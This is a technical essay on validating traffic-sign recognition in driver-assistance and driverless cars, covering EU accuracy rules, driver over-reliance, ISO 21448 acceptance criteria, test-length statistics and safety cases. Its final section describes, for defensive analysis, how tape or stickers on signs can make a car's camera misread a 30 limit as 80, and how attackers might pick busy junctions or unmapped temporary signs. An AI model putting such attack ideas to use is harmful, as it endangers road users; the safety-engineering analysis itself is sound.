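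In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 100 km/h with another half a second behind it, and the second driver needs two seconds to start braking. The first car mistakes a billboard for a 40 km/h speed limit sign and slows at 3 m/s². If its driver does nothing, the second driver has to brake hard, at about 5.3 m/s², to avoid a collision. If the first driver presses the accelerator after 1.5 seconds and holds the car's speed at that point, the second driver needs to brake at only about 1.2 m/s². A correction within a second or two therefore makes a large difference, but the first driver has to be paying attention to make it.

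### The accuracy the regulation demands

The consolidated text of September 2023 keeps the 2021 accuracy requirement. The European Commission requires the system to determine the correct limit over at least 90 per cent of the total test distance, and over at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road (urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads). The test drive covers 400 km of public roads, at least 15 per cent of it in darkness, but the testers may stop after 300 km if the result has settled. Manufacturers must maintain this accuracy for 14 years after they build the vehicle.

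A car can thus pass with the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km. If each error lasted 500 metres, it could make 80 errors in one drive and still pass. The score also counts limits that are too high the same as limits that are too low, although the first can lead to speeding through roadworks and the second to a rear collision.

The Commission requires this accuracy only under good conditions. The signs must be uncovered and free of significant damage, such as fading or vandalism. The view of the sign must be clear for at least one second, with no blinding sunlight and no fog, heavy rain or snow that makes signs hard to see. Most of the problems in recital 6 therefore fall outside the accuracy requirement, and accuracy on ordinary roads can be lower. For those problems, the regulation relies mainly on the driver. The car must show one signal in certain situations when it has no limit to display,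 and another when something other than passing glare blocks the sensor. Neither signal appears if the camera reads 30 as 80 with high confidence.

The regulation also requires owner's manuals to explain clearly that the system's indications do not affect the actual speed limit, that the driver is ultimately responsible for obeying that limit, and that the system needs periodic updates. Because these disclaimers are mandatory, their presence in a European manual is little evidence of how accurate the manufacturer thinks its system is.

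ISO counts the user manual as a measure against foreseeable misuse, along with a better display and a system that monitors and warns the driver. The manual is probably the weakest of these for sign errors, because drivers can learn from it that the display is sometimes wrong, but not whether it is wrong at a given moment.

### Drivers who stop reading signs

The comparison with a car that has no sign reader holds only if drivers keep reading signs as carefully as before. Suppose drivers alone overlook 5 signs in 100 and the assistance gets 10 in 100 wrong. If drivers keep reading and the two kinds of error are independent, both fail at only 0.5 signs in 100, a tenth of the original rate. If drivers rely only on the display, they go wrong at 10 signs in 100, twice as many as without the assistance. The error rate is the same with and without the assistance when drivers rely on the display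 at a little under half of all signs.

These figures are only illustrative, but the argument depends on their real values. Camera tests can supply the 10, but they don't measure how often drivers rely on the camera. The 0.5 is also optimistic, because fog, low sun or an overgrown branch can hide a sign from both the driver and the camera.

Better accuracy might even make the problem worse in one respect, because a driver whose car has shown the right limit at every sign for a month has little reason to check the next one. If the remaining errors occur mostly at roadworks and damaged signs, a driver who has lost the habit of checking will lack it where it is most needed.

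ISO recognises this mechanism, noting that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system's performance. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is within the scope of the standard, so the manufacturer cannot dismiss indirect misuse, such as falling asleep at level 2, as the driver's fault. Under the 2022 definitions, a system's inability to prevent such misuse, or to detect and mitigate it, can be a functional insufficiency. A car can therefore fall short in how it deals with a driver who isn't checking the signs, as well as in how it reads them.

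ISO gives the example of a car that steers wrongly while its driver is inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to notice. A misread sign could lead to a similar failure. For example, a level 2 car that sets its speed from signs could misread a dirty 30 as an 80 at the edge of a town while the driver is looking at a phone and wearing sunglasses that prevent the camera from detecting the distraction. An analyst who writes that the driver will correct the error has to consider how likely the driver is to be using a phone and wearing sunglasses, as well as how likely the sign is to be dirty.

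How much this matters depends on the function. With a simple speed warning, the driver still steers and works the accelerator, so they have good reason to watch the road, but they can do that without reading the signs. Monitoring the driver does not fully solve the problem either. In 2019, ISO mentioned a warning when the driver lets go of the steering wheel as one measure, but a driver with both hands on the wheel can still follow a wrong limit.

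The Commission has collected some data on how people use speed assistance. Under the 2021 regulation, manufacturers report how much of the time or distance drivers have it switched on, and how much they observe or override the limit it determines. National authorities were to pass these figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years, starting in July 2024. But the figures are a poor measure of how much drivers rely on the system. A driver who overrides the limit may be correcting a misreading or may simply want to go faster, and one who obeys a false limit counts as observing it.

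A direct experiment would show drivers false speed limits at known points, in a simulator or on a closed road, and record how many notice and how long they take. It would have to include people who have used the system for some weeks, since new users may still be checking every sign.

### Components with a low safety rating

The expectation that the driver will step in also affects which components a company analyses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, argues that this expectation helps sustain the mistaken belief that components rated QM under ISO 26262 have no SOTIF hazards.

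The paper's main example is a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car misidentifies a similar road nearby as the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The ISO 26262 analysis gives severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which results in QM. The stated reason is that the hazard is not relevant to safety, because the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. The ISO 21448 analysis also gives S2 and C2, and since both are above zero, the developers have to assess the residual risk.

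The ratings don't support the stated reason. C2 means "normally controllable", so the analysts did not assume every driver would cope. The hazard is rated QM because exposure is low. With the same severity and controllability, it would be rated integrity level A at E3 and B at E4. The ISO 21448 analysis leaves exposure out at this stage, so the hazard fails it despite the QM rating.

This applies to sign readers too. ISO 26262 assigns QM to every hazard rated S1 and C1, however often the driving situation arises. A gentle but unnecessary slowing could well receive those ratings, but it would still need an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448.

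The paper's example involves locating the car rather than reading signs, and the engineers assume that its residual risk is too high without estimating it. The paper also gives ISO's rule in two versions. In one, a hazard needs further work if either severity or controllability is above zero, and in the other only if both are. The second matches the 2019 wording and the paper's example. Under the first, even a hazard that any driver could control would need an acceptance criterion, so the driver argument could never apply. The main claim holds under either version, because a hazard can be rated QM even when severity and controllability are both above zero.

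### Where the argument stops

The driver argument weakens at level 2 and fails at level 3. A level 2 car steers and sets its own speed, which leaves the driver less to do. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* adds that drivers may not know in which conditions a hands-off feature is safe to use, in which case they cannot judge when to intervene.

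At level 3, ISO expects that the person who stays ready to take over may be doing something other than driving. That person has probably not seen the sign. They could still respond to a request from the car, but a sign misread with high confidence would not by itself trigger one.

The EU rules make much the same distinction. The European Commission lets manufacturers design speed assistance to switch off automatically, without telling the driver, while another system controls the speed and detects and responds to what happens on the road. The 90 per cent threshold applies to an aid for a human driver, so the maker of a self-driving car cannot use it to show that the car reads signs well enough.

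Without a driver, controllability depends on other road users, whose ability to control a hazardous event is often limited, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out. Controllability also varies with the error. If a driverless car slows for a billboard, an attentive driver behind it has a fair chance of braking in time, but if it misses a stop sign, a driver on the main road may have a second or less to react. The developers therefore have to show that missed stop signs are rare, because they can't count on anybody to correct them.

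## The case for measuring the remaining risk against a limit

Outsiders can check a claim that a driverless car rarely misses stop signs only if "rarely" is defined by a number. Engineers who favour measurement therefore want developers to state a limit before testing and then show with data that the car stays within it.

In ISO 21448, the limit is an acceptance criterion, which is used to judge whether any unreasonable risk remains. The test result that serves as evidence that the criterion is met is a validation target. For example, a criterion could be one accident per a set number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics, and a target could be an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour (ISO, 2022).

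Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to accept a risk merely because it exists. With such a limit, Khan and Vijay would have needed an error rate for their speed assistance, and ISO would have needed a figure for the drinks can it accepted as rare. A stated limit also lets a critic accept the test data and still argue that the limit is too lax.

ISO 21448 allows a manufacturer to state its acceptance criterion in words. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* finds that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 never require a manufacturer to put a number on risk, although the rationales the standard suggests are mostly numerical. A manufacturer that chooses a numerical limit on harm has to estimate every step between the misread sign and the injury, which it could avoid by wording its criterion loosely. The limit itself cannot be calculated, because ISO defines unreasonable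 risk as risk that is unacceptable according to society's moral concepts.

### Which limit

ISO 21448 names several principles from which a manufacturer can derive a criterion, and a manufacturer can also adopt a fixed rate of harm.

| Principle | What the new system has to achieve | What that could mean for a sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB or GAME) | Overall risk not significantly higher than that of comparable systems in use | No more dangerous misreadings than the previous model |
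| Positive risk balance | Prevents more harm than it causes | Fewer injuries from misread signs than it avoids by reading signs that drivers overlook |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would demand a disproportionate sacrifice | A map check or a better camera, unless the cost is out of proportion |
| Minimal endogenous mortality | Adds very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | A small share of a small allowance, since signs are one hazard among many |
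| Absolute rate | Harm stays below a fixed figure | At most so many severe injuries per hour from missed signs |

The same car can be acceptable under one of these principles and unacceptable under another. Under GAMAB, ISO allowed one hazard to grow if others shrank enough to compensate, so a new sign reader could miss more stop signs than the old one if it also braked less often for billboards. A separate limit on missed stop signs would prevent that. ISO suggested ALARP for novel technology where no good practice exists yet, but ALARP requires a judgement about cost that outsiders will find hard to check.

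According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), developers rely heavily on databases of fatal crashes or studies of ordinary driving, from which they take the average number of deaths or crashes per mile or per hour. This average is convenient but not very demanding, because it includes people who drive drunk, tired or too fast.

Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a preview of a conference talk, objects to all the principles based on rates. A limit such as 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour looks tiny to one driver but does not match the field record of mature safety-critical systems in cars. If 10 million cars each drive 300 hours a year, one function could kill three people every year and still meet the limit. The talk proposes "effectively no fleet incidents" instead. Under such a rule, the limit for each car would presumably tighten as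 the manufacturer sold more cars, which suits software that makes the same mistake in every copy.

### What regulators require of self-driving cars

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. According to *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) by DGITM, the French government's transport directorate, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives its validation targets from them. The manufacturer thus proposes the limit by which the authority will judge it, but it has to take account of accident data, the state of the art and the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, where such information is available. A careful driver is a stricter comparison than the average driver.

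The regulation also requires the car to have certain abilities, including detecting and responding to traffic signs. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a low overall injury rate if its car ignores signs. DGITM treats such required scenarios as a supplement to risk weighted by frequency, and compares them to a driving test, which a candidate fails for driving through a stop sign even if the road was empty.

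DGITM also says that when an approved vehicle starts work on a particular route, the operator has to reassess junctions if the route has many more of them than the approval assumed, if the speeds there differ, or if something blocks the view. All three conditions affect the risk from misread or unread stop signs. A car that met its risk limit in a town with few stop signs may exceed it in a town with many.

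The regulation is still in force, with amendments. The text the European Commission (2026) adopted in March 2026 requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and service providers so that those companies' safety management meets most of the same requirements. For sign reading, that could include the companies that supply the camera software and the map. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has issued guidance on the regulation with an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

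The 2022 version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, required auditors of a manufacturer's safety case to be competent in ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* adds that a German ordinance treats compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Since the standard accepts criteria stated in words, neither rule guarantees that an auditor will see a numerical limit.

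### From accepted harm to a tolerable rate

Testing directly for injuries is impractical. If the limit is one severe injury in 10 million hours, the car would have to drive about 30 million hours without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit. Fifty cars driving ten hours a day would take more than 160 years. Developers therefore convert the limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour, which is more frequent and easier to count.

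Annex C of the 2022 edition contains the conversion:

R = A / (P1 × P2 × P3)

R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour and A is the accepted rate of harm. P1 is the chance that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, P2 is the chance that the people involved then fail to control it, and P3 is the chance that the outcome is severe enough to count. The smaller these chances are, the higher R can be.

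The standard applies this thinking to false emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the 2022 example gets from collision statistics to a test. Developers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. They can add a safety factor and adjust for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake. The simplest version requires the car to brake falsely no more often than people have rear-end collisions, which is strict because most false braking does not cause a crash.

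Dividing by the P terms removes this excess. Suppose the limit is one rear-end collision per 2 million kilometres, and one false braking in 100 causes a collision. The car is then allowed one false braking per 20,000 kilometres. At 95 per cent confidence, the required test distance falls from about 6 million kilometres to about 60,000.

ISO had already used a similar method in 2019, with a single combined probability. A simulation drew following distances and reaction times from known distributions and counted how often false braking ended in a collision. The developers multiplied that share by the distance between collisions to get the test distance, in this case 20,000 kilometres. The later formula gives the same rate but adds a factor of three for confidence. Without that factor, driving the test distance with no false braking gives only 63 per cent confidence. ISO let developers lengthen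 the test with an assurance coefficient or argue that the model was cautious enough without one.

### A stop sign as an example

In this example, a car stops at stop signs by itself while its driver supervises. The hazardous behaviour is entering the junction without stopping because the car missed the sign. The numbers are illustrative. The accepted rate of severe injury is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours. Crossing traffic is present at one in 100 missed signs, nobody brakes in time in one in ten of those cases, and one in ten of the resulting collisions causes a severe injury.

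| Quantity | With a supervising driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| A, accepted severe injuries per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| P1, crossing traffic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P2, nobody avoids the collision | 0.1 | 1 |
| P3, severe injury | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R, tolerable missed signs per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Test without a missed sign, 95% confidence | About 3,000 hours | About 30,000 hours |
| Tolerable misses at ten stop signs an hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

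With a driver, 10,000 missed signs lead to 100 encounters with crossing traffic, ten collisions and one severe injury. The car may therefore miss 10,000 signs in 10 million hours, or one every 1,000 hours. Without a driver, the table sets P2 to 1, which also assumes that the crossing driver never brakes in time. That is pessimistic, but a developer who wants a lower value has to show how often other drivers would avoid the collision.

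The test length follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If a car at the limit misses one sign per 1,000 hours on average, its chance of missing none in T hours is e^(−T/1000). That chance falls to 5 per cent, or one in 20, at T = −ln(0.05) × 1,000, which is about 3,000 hours.

Cars that meet the limit can also fail this test. One that misses signs at half the tolerable rate has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 hours without a miss, and one that is ten times better than required fails about one time in four. Betschinske and colleagues point out that developers should not keep driving after a miss until the average looks acceptable, because that raises the chance of passing a system that misses too many signs. They can decide beforehand to allow one miss, but the test then takes about 4,700 hours.

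The miss rate per sign that an hourly limit allows depends on where the car drives. A limit of one miss in 1,000 hours allows one miss in 10,000 stop signs if the car passes ten an hour, one in 1,000 if it passes one an hour, and one in 40,000 if it passes 40. An hourly rate therefore shows little about how well a car reads signs unless the manufacturer also gives the number of signs per hour. Frame-by-frame scores such as those of Mishra and colleagues don't provide a rate per sign, because they don't count whole signs.

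### Weak points in the formula

Each of the three probabilities can change with the cause of the error, though they look like constants. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects that the annex leaves out some of the conditions they depend on. The chance of a severe outcome, for example, should depend on the behaviour and the situation as well as on the failure of control.

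For signs, this matters most in P2. A low sun that hides a stop sign from the camera also dazzles the driver. If the driver fails in half of these cases instead of a tenth, the tolerable rate drops from one missed sign in 1,000 hours to one in 5,000, and the test grows to about 15,000 hours. A value of P2 from a clear day would have made the tolerable rate too high and the test too short, because the camera was missing most of its signs at sunset.

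The annex also covers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same injury. A car can enter a junction wrongly because it missed a stop sign, misread a traffic light or failed to see a cyclist. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* therefore adds up the contributions of all known combinations of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. If ten behaviours share the allowance of 10⁻⁷ equally, missed stop signs are allowed 10⁻⁸, and the test with a driver takes 30,000 hours instead of 3,000. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly divide a crash limit among combinations of behaviour and situation, with a separate limit for each severity class.

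Finally, the probabilities depend on the car. A system that mostly uses motorways meets fewer stop signs than one that often drives through residential streets, so field data from an older model may not apply to a new one. The standard's example treats the values as known from field data. This may be fair for an emergency brake that rarely acts, but it is less convincing for a system that drives all the time and influences which situations it enters.

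### Why hours of driving mislead

The calculation so far assumes that encounters with signs are independent trials, but signs stay in place, so a test car can pass the same one many times. Driving past the same clean stop sign every morning adds little evidence after the first few passes, and the car may miss a sign half covered by a hedge on most passes.

Statisticians use a correlation, ρ, to describe how closely a car's results on the same sign are related. At ρ = 0, knowing whether the car misread a sign yesterday doesn't help predict whether it will misread it today, while at ρ = 1 it misreads a given sign either always or never. If the car passes each sign m times, the variance of the observed error rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent trials. Dividing the total number of passes by this factor gives the number of independent passes that would provide the same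 evidence.

Suppose the test cars spend the 3,000 hours on a route with 100 stop signs and pass each sign 300 times without a miss. As the table shows, those 30,000 passes can prove little.

| Correlation ρ | Factor | Equivalent independent passes | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 970 | 1 in 320 |
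| 0.5 | 150 | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 1 in 33 |

The last column is approximate, because the factor is exact for the variance but not for a test that ends without errors. Still, correlation clearly weakens the evidence. Even a correlation of 0.01 removes three quarters of it. With a correlation of 0.5, the test falls short of the required one in 10,000 by a factor of about 150, although the log shows 3,000 hours without an error. To avoid this loss, the developers would need 30,000 different stop signs, or at least far more than 100.

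The developers also can't estimate the correlation ρ from such a test if the cars never miss a sign, because the data contain no misses to estimate it from. Data from an earlier software version that made more mistakes could help, as could a record of doubtful readings at each sign, but the developers would have to argue that the final version behaves in the same way.

Adding test cars doesn't solve the problem if they run the same software on the same roads. Testing in varied weather lowers the correlation but doesn't solve the problem either, because the sign and the hedge in front of it stay in the same place. ISO noted in 2019 that test drives may not cover every road and that drivers repeat a few routes in varying conditions, but its stopping rule still counted hours or kilometres.

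The same concentration affects people after the sale. Suppose every driverless car of a certain make misses one badly placed stop sign but reads 100,000 others correctly. The average of one miss in 100,000 meets the limit. If 50 of these cars pass the sign each day, the illustrative probabilities give a severe injury there about every 20 days, and the people who live at that junction bear nearly all the risk.

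A limit on average risk can't protect specific road users from systematic errors, so the standard has a separate rule against them. In the 2022 edition, that rule refers to unreasonable risk for specific road users. Measurement can help developers meet it too, if they record results for each sign as well as for the fleet. The Poisson model's assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for signs that somebody has altered, and whether an attack can have a rate at all is disputed.

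### Getting more evidence from fewer hours

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of reducing the amount of driving. They conclude that several are promising, but that all have gaps or other serious weaknesses and nothing they found can fully replace road tests. They describe their ratings as subjective.

One method splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the car fails when it does, so that developers can measure the two separately. Suppose a driverless car meets a badly faded stop sign once in 100 hours and misses only faded ones. To stay within a limit of one miss in 10,000 hours, it may miss at most one faded sign in 100. Testing it on about 300 different faded signs without a miss would support that at 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary driving would require about 30,000 hours without a miss to give the same confidence.

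The frequency of faded signs is also an estimate, so its uncertainty adds to that of the camera's error rate on them. For 95 per cent confidence overall, the developers could establish each figure at 97.5 per cent. They would then need about 370 faded signs and a cautious upper value for how often faded signs occur. The saving is still large, but it depends on choosing the faded signs fairly, since almost any camera would do well on lightly faded ones. The developers also have to show that clean signs and other conditions add almost nothing to the risk, or give each of them a share of the limit.

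Another method uses redundancy: a driverless car that stops whenever either its camera or its map reports a stop sign fails only when both do. A camera that misses one sign in 1,000 and a map that lacks one in 100 would together miss one in 100,000, which is the illustrative limit for a driverless car. Testing them separately, at 97.5 per cent confidence each, takes about 3,700 signs for the camera and 370 for the map, compared with some 300,000 for testing the two together.

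The multiplication is valid only if the map and the camera fail independently. A sign that workers put up last week is missing from the map, and if it stands on a temporary post at an odd angle, the camera may miss it too. Betschinske and colleagues insist on analyzing such shared weaknesses, and describe a statistical model, the beta-binomial, that allows for dependence between sensors. A car that stops whenever either source indicates a sign will also make more unnecessary stops, which need their own limit.

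The developers could get more trials per hour by choosing routes with more signs, but Betschinske and colleagues rate such routes poorly, both for threats to validity and for readiness. The signs in a city centre, for example, may be newer and better lit than those on country roads. Someone would have to work out how to convert the results back to ordinary driving.

Every software update puts the old evidence in doubt. Recorded video helps because developers can run the new software on old recordings, and ISO recommended in 2019 that they keep the ability to do so. This method suits sign reading better than steering because the signs on the recording don't react to the car. The recordings have to come from a similar camera, and a good result proves little if the developers trained the software on them.

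### Assembling the safety case

The test result is only one part of the argument that a manufacturer makes to itself and to the authorities. Clause 12 of ISO 21448 calls for an argument that the developers have achieved SOTIF, and they base the recommendation to release the car on it. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case. The bibliography of the 2022 edition lists the Goal Structuring Notation, a method of drawing safety cases as trees. The top claim branches into narrower claims until each has a piece of evidence to support it, and notes record the context and assumptions.

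For a driverless car and stop signs, the tree could include these parts:

| Part of the tree | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Missed stop signs cause no unreasonable risk where the car operates |
| Context | The towns, speeds, weather and software version concerned |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one severe injury in 10 million hours |
| Narrower claim about the average | The car misses at most one stop sign in 100,000 |
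| Evidence for it | Number of different signs passed, number missed, conditions on each pass |
| Narrower claim about single places | The car does not repeatedly miss the sign at any known junction |
| Evidence for it | Repeat drives past every sign that gave a doubtful reading |
| Assumption | At most one missed sign in 100 coincides with crossing traffic |

Writing the argument out this way lets a reviewer challenge it. The assumption about crossing traffic matters as much as the test, because if the true figure is one in ten, the tolerable miss rate falls to one in a million. A safety case makes an unmeasured number harder to overlook, though it can't make up for weak evidence.

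The release decision leaves more room for judgment than the statistical test does. ISO's 2019 edition allowed "conditional acceptance" when the developers had observed a potentially hazardous behaviour but could argue, with evidence, that the risk was not unreasonable. Suppose a test car misses a stop sign after 2,000 of the planned 3,000 hours. Under the stopping rule, the test has failed, and depending on the severity, the developers must change the system and start again. Under conditional acceptance, they could instead argue that a freak reflection caused the miss. They might be right, but without at least an estimate of how often such reflections occur, they can't show that the remaining risk is within the limit.

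Published arguments from the industry are less specific. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper available from the BMW Group, draws on car makers, suppliers and technology companies. It describes a method for breaking safety principles down into abilities, components and tests to demonstrate a positive risk balance at levels 3 and 4. The companies present it as a contribution to a standard, not as a standard itself or a final statement. It does not commit any of them to a particular error rate for signs.

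BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), the British publication of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, is a more formal document that gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety at levels 3 and 4. It exempts systems already in use or under development when it appeared in May 2025, so it probably does not apply to most of the driverless cars now on the road. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft suggested that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as good level 2 systems. They object that the test distance becomes unfeasible at higher levels if developers calculate it as they do for level 2.

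Mercedes-Benz has German type approval for its Drive Pilot system and says it meets UN Regulation No. 157. Approval shows that an authority found the safety case sufficient, but the public does not learn from it how many signs the car misread in testing. To check a claim about stop signs, an outsider would need the accepted rate of injury, the assumed probabilities, the number of different signs in the test and the number the car missed. Total hours or kilometres can't replace the count of different signs.

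## The case for leaving altered signs to cybersecurity

A count of different signs shows how well a car reads roads as the test drivers found them, but not what it will do after somebody sticks tape on a 30 sign so that passing cars read 80. An altered sign is one whose appearance a person has changed for any reason, so signs with graffiti count. An attacked sign is one that somebody altered to make a vehicle misread it. The case for leaving altered signs to cybersecurity engineers rests on the wording of the standards and on the difference between a hazard that arises by chance and a person trying to cause one. Both arguments are much stronger for attacked signs than for graffiti.

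### What ISO 21448 leaves out

The scope clause of the 2022 edition excludes "cybersecurity threats", with no exception for threats that leave the car's software untouched. A table in the introduction matches causes of hazardous events to standards, and it lists only ISO/SAE 21434 for an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". Other rows, including the one on the vehicle's surroundings, list several standards, so the committee could have assigned attacks to more than one.

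The standard's definition of misuse supports the same reading less directly, because it excludes using the system with the intention to cause harm. Someone who puts tape on a sign is not using the car, so the definition does not strictly apply. But it would be odd for the standard to exclude a driver who intends harm and include a stranger with the same intention.

The scope clause also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The 2021 draft gave the example of a fake hand that a driver attaches to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. Like tape on a sign, the fake hand deceives a sensor without changing the software. But the person using the fake hand is the driver, who mainly endangers the car he is in.

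The exclusion of cybersecurity became broader between the draft and the published standard:

| Part of the text | 2021 draft | 2022 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope clause | Excludes "attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" | Excludes "cybersecurity threats" |
| Introduction | States that the document does not consider security | Has no such sentence |
| Table of causes | Names ISO/SAE 21434 or its predecessor SAE J3061 for attacks on security vulnerabilities | Names ISO/SAE 21434 for the same attacks |

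Under the draft's scope clause, an engineer could have argued that ISO 21448 still covered a taped sign, because someone who tapes a sign doesn't break into anything and so exploits no security vulnerability. The published clause makes that argument harder, since a threat need not involve a vulnerability in the vehicle. However, the draft's introduction already set security aside, so the committee may simply have moved a general exclusion into the scope clause.

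The 2022 edition also does not define "cybersecurity threat", and its table kept the narrower wording. Read literally, the two passages could leave a taped sign covered by no standard, if the sign is a cybersecurity threat but not an attack on a security vulnerability. The case for the cybersecurity standard therefore depends on whether its own terms cover a sign reader that somebody has deceived.

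### Whether a misreading can be a vulnerability

On a plain reading, the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), cover altered signs. The standard defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit as part of an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions to bring about a threat scenario. None of these definitions requires the attacker to enter the car's network or touch the car. If two strips of tape make the camera software read 30 as 80, the software has a characteristic that leads to undesirable behaviour, and buying the tape and sticking it on the sign are deliberate actions that exploit it.

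A threat scenario must also compromise a cybersecurity property of something valuable, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For a taped sign, the obvious candidate is the integrity of the car's speed-limit value. ISO/SAE's definition is loose enough to include the correctness of this value, because it counts any attribute that can be worth protecting as a cybersecurity property. This holds even if integrity is taken in its usual sense, that nobody has changed data without permission, which doesn't fit a case where the software itself computed the wrong value from an accurate picture of the sign.

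ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of vehicles, so the sign itself is outside its scope. Engineers may consider systems outside the vehicle, such as servers, but this doesn't bring those systems into scope. A manufacturer can therefore use the standard to examine how its camera software responds to tape on a sign, but not to make a road authority protect its signs.

Specialists in vehicle security already treat altered signs as their concern. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a joint report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the JRC, gives stickers on a stop sign as a typical example of an attack and notes that such attacks may not require access to the vehicle's internal system. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences for vehicle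 cameras, reviews 42 security papers and sorts the attacks into eight classes, one of which is printed images and stickers on objects. It uses ISO/SAE 21434 to rate the risk of attacks. Both publications show how security researchers work, though one would expect them to see the problem as one of security.

Under these definitions, the two standards can describe the same flaw in the same software. The limit on the camera software that makes it vulnerable to tape is also a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. ISO/SAE's first example of a weakness is a missing requirement or specification, which would be an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448. The difference between the standards is whether a person deliberately exploited the flaw.

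For the same reason, ISO/SAE 21434 does not readily cover graffiti. A teenager who sprays his name across a speed sign acts deliberately, but not to make cars misread it, so there is no threat scenario in the standard's sense. Dividing the work strictly by cause would leave graffiti, dirt and fading to ISO 21448 and send only signs altered to mislead cars to the cybersecurity team. That division is consistent as long as someone can tell those signs from the rest.

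### Why an attacker calls for another method

When a manufacturer improves its software, snow stays the same, but an attacker may look for another pattern that fools the new version. A test drive past 30,000 stop signs can support a claim about faded signs, because next year's faded signs will probably resemble this year's. It cannot support such a claim about attacks, because the number of attacked signs could be zero for years and then jump in the week after somebody publishes a pattern that works on a popular car.

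Attackers also choose the place and time, which undermines the conversion from accepted harm to a tolerable rate of missed signs. In the illustrative stop-sign calculation, crossing traffic was present at one in 100 missed signs. An attacker can alter a sign at a busy junction just before the evening rush, so that crossing traffic is almost always present. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 1 and the others stay the same, the tolerable rate for a car with a supervising driver falls from one missed sign in 1,000 hours to one in 100,000. The other probabilities may change too, since the attacker can choose a junction with a poor view.

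An attacker can weaken redundancy in the same way. If they know that the car checks its camera against a map, they can choose to alter a temporary sign at roadworks, which the map may not show.

ISO/SAE 21434 avoids the problem of frequency by defining risk by an attack's impact and its feasibility, which is how easily somebody could carry it out, rather than by the probability of harm. A manufacturer can therefore rate an attack that nobody has yet tried, but the rating doesn't measure how often anyone will want to try it.

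Defences against attackers also need some secrecy. A SOTIF analysis produces lists of triggering conditions, and test teams, suppliers and auditors all have good reason to see them. A list of tape patterns that make a system read a 30 as an 80 would also be useful to an attacker. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for companies to have rules for sharing cybersecurity information and refers to ISO 29147, a separate standard on disclosing vulnerabilities. But secrecy helps less with signs than with passwords. In the attack model of *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the attacker has no access to the recognition system and works only by changing the sign.

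The last reason is that the work continues after the car goes on sale. ISO/SAE 21434 has clauses on continual monitoring, incident response and updates, which it presents as a response to changes such as new attack technologies. Dede and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers validate AI models throughout their life, collect threat intelligence, and plan how to handle incidents and deploy patches. ISO 21448 has its own clause on field monitoring, so the two standards differ partly in emphasis. Still, a SOTIF team that monitors its own fleet learns about an attack after a car has misread a sign, while a security team that also follows what attackers publish can learn about it earlier.

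### A threat analysis of a taped speed sign

ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks with a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The table applies the TARA steps listed in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) to a level 2 car that sets its speed from road signs. In this example, somebody has put tape on a 30 sign outside a school so that the car reads it as 80. Breier and Hou write about attacks on electronic hardware, so this analysis of a road sign is an illustration.

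| Step | What the analyst does | Taped 30 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Lists what is worth protecting and the damage that could follow if it is compromised | The speed-limit value in the car, and a child whom the car hits at 80 km/h |
| Threat scenarios | Describes how somebody could compromise the asset | Somebody changes the sign so that the software reports 80 |
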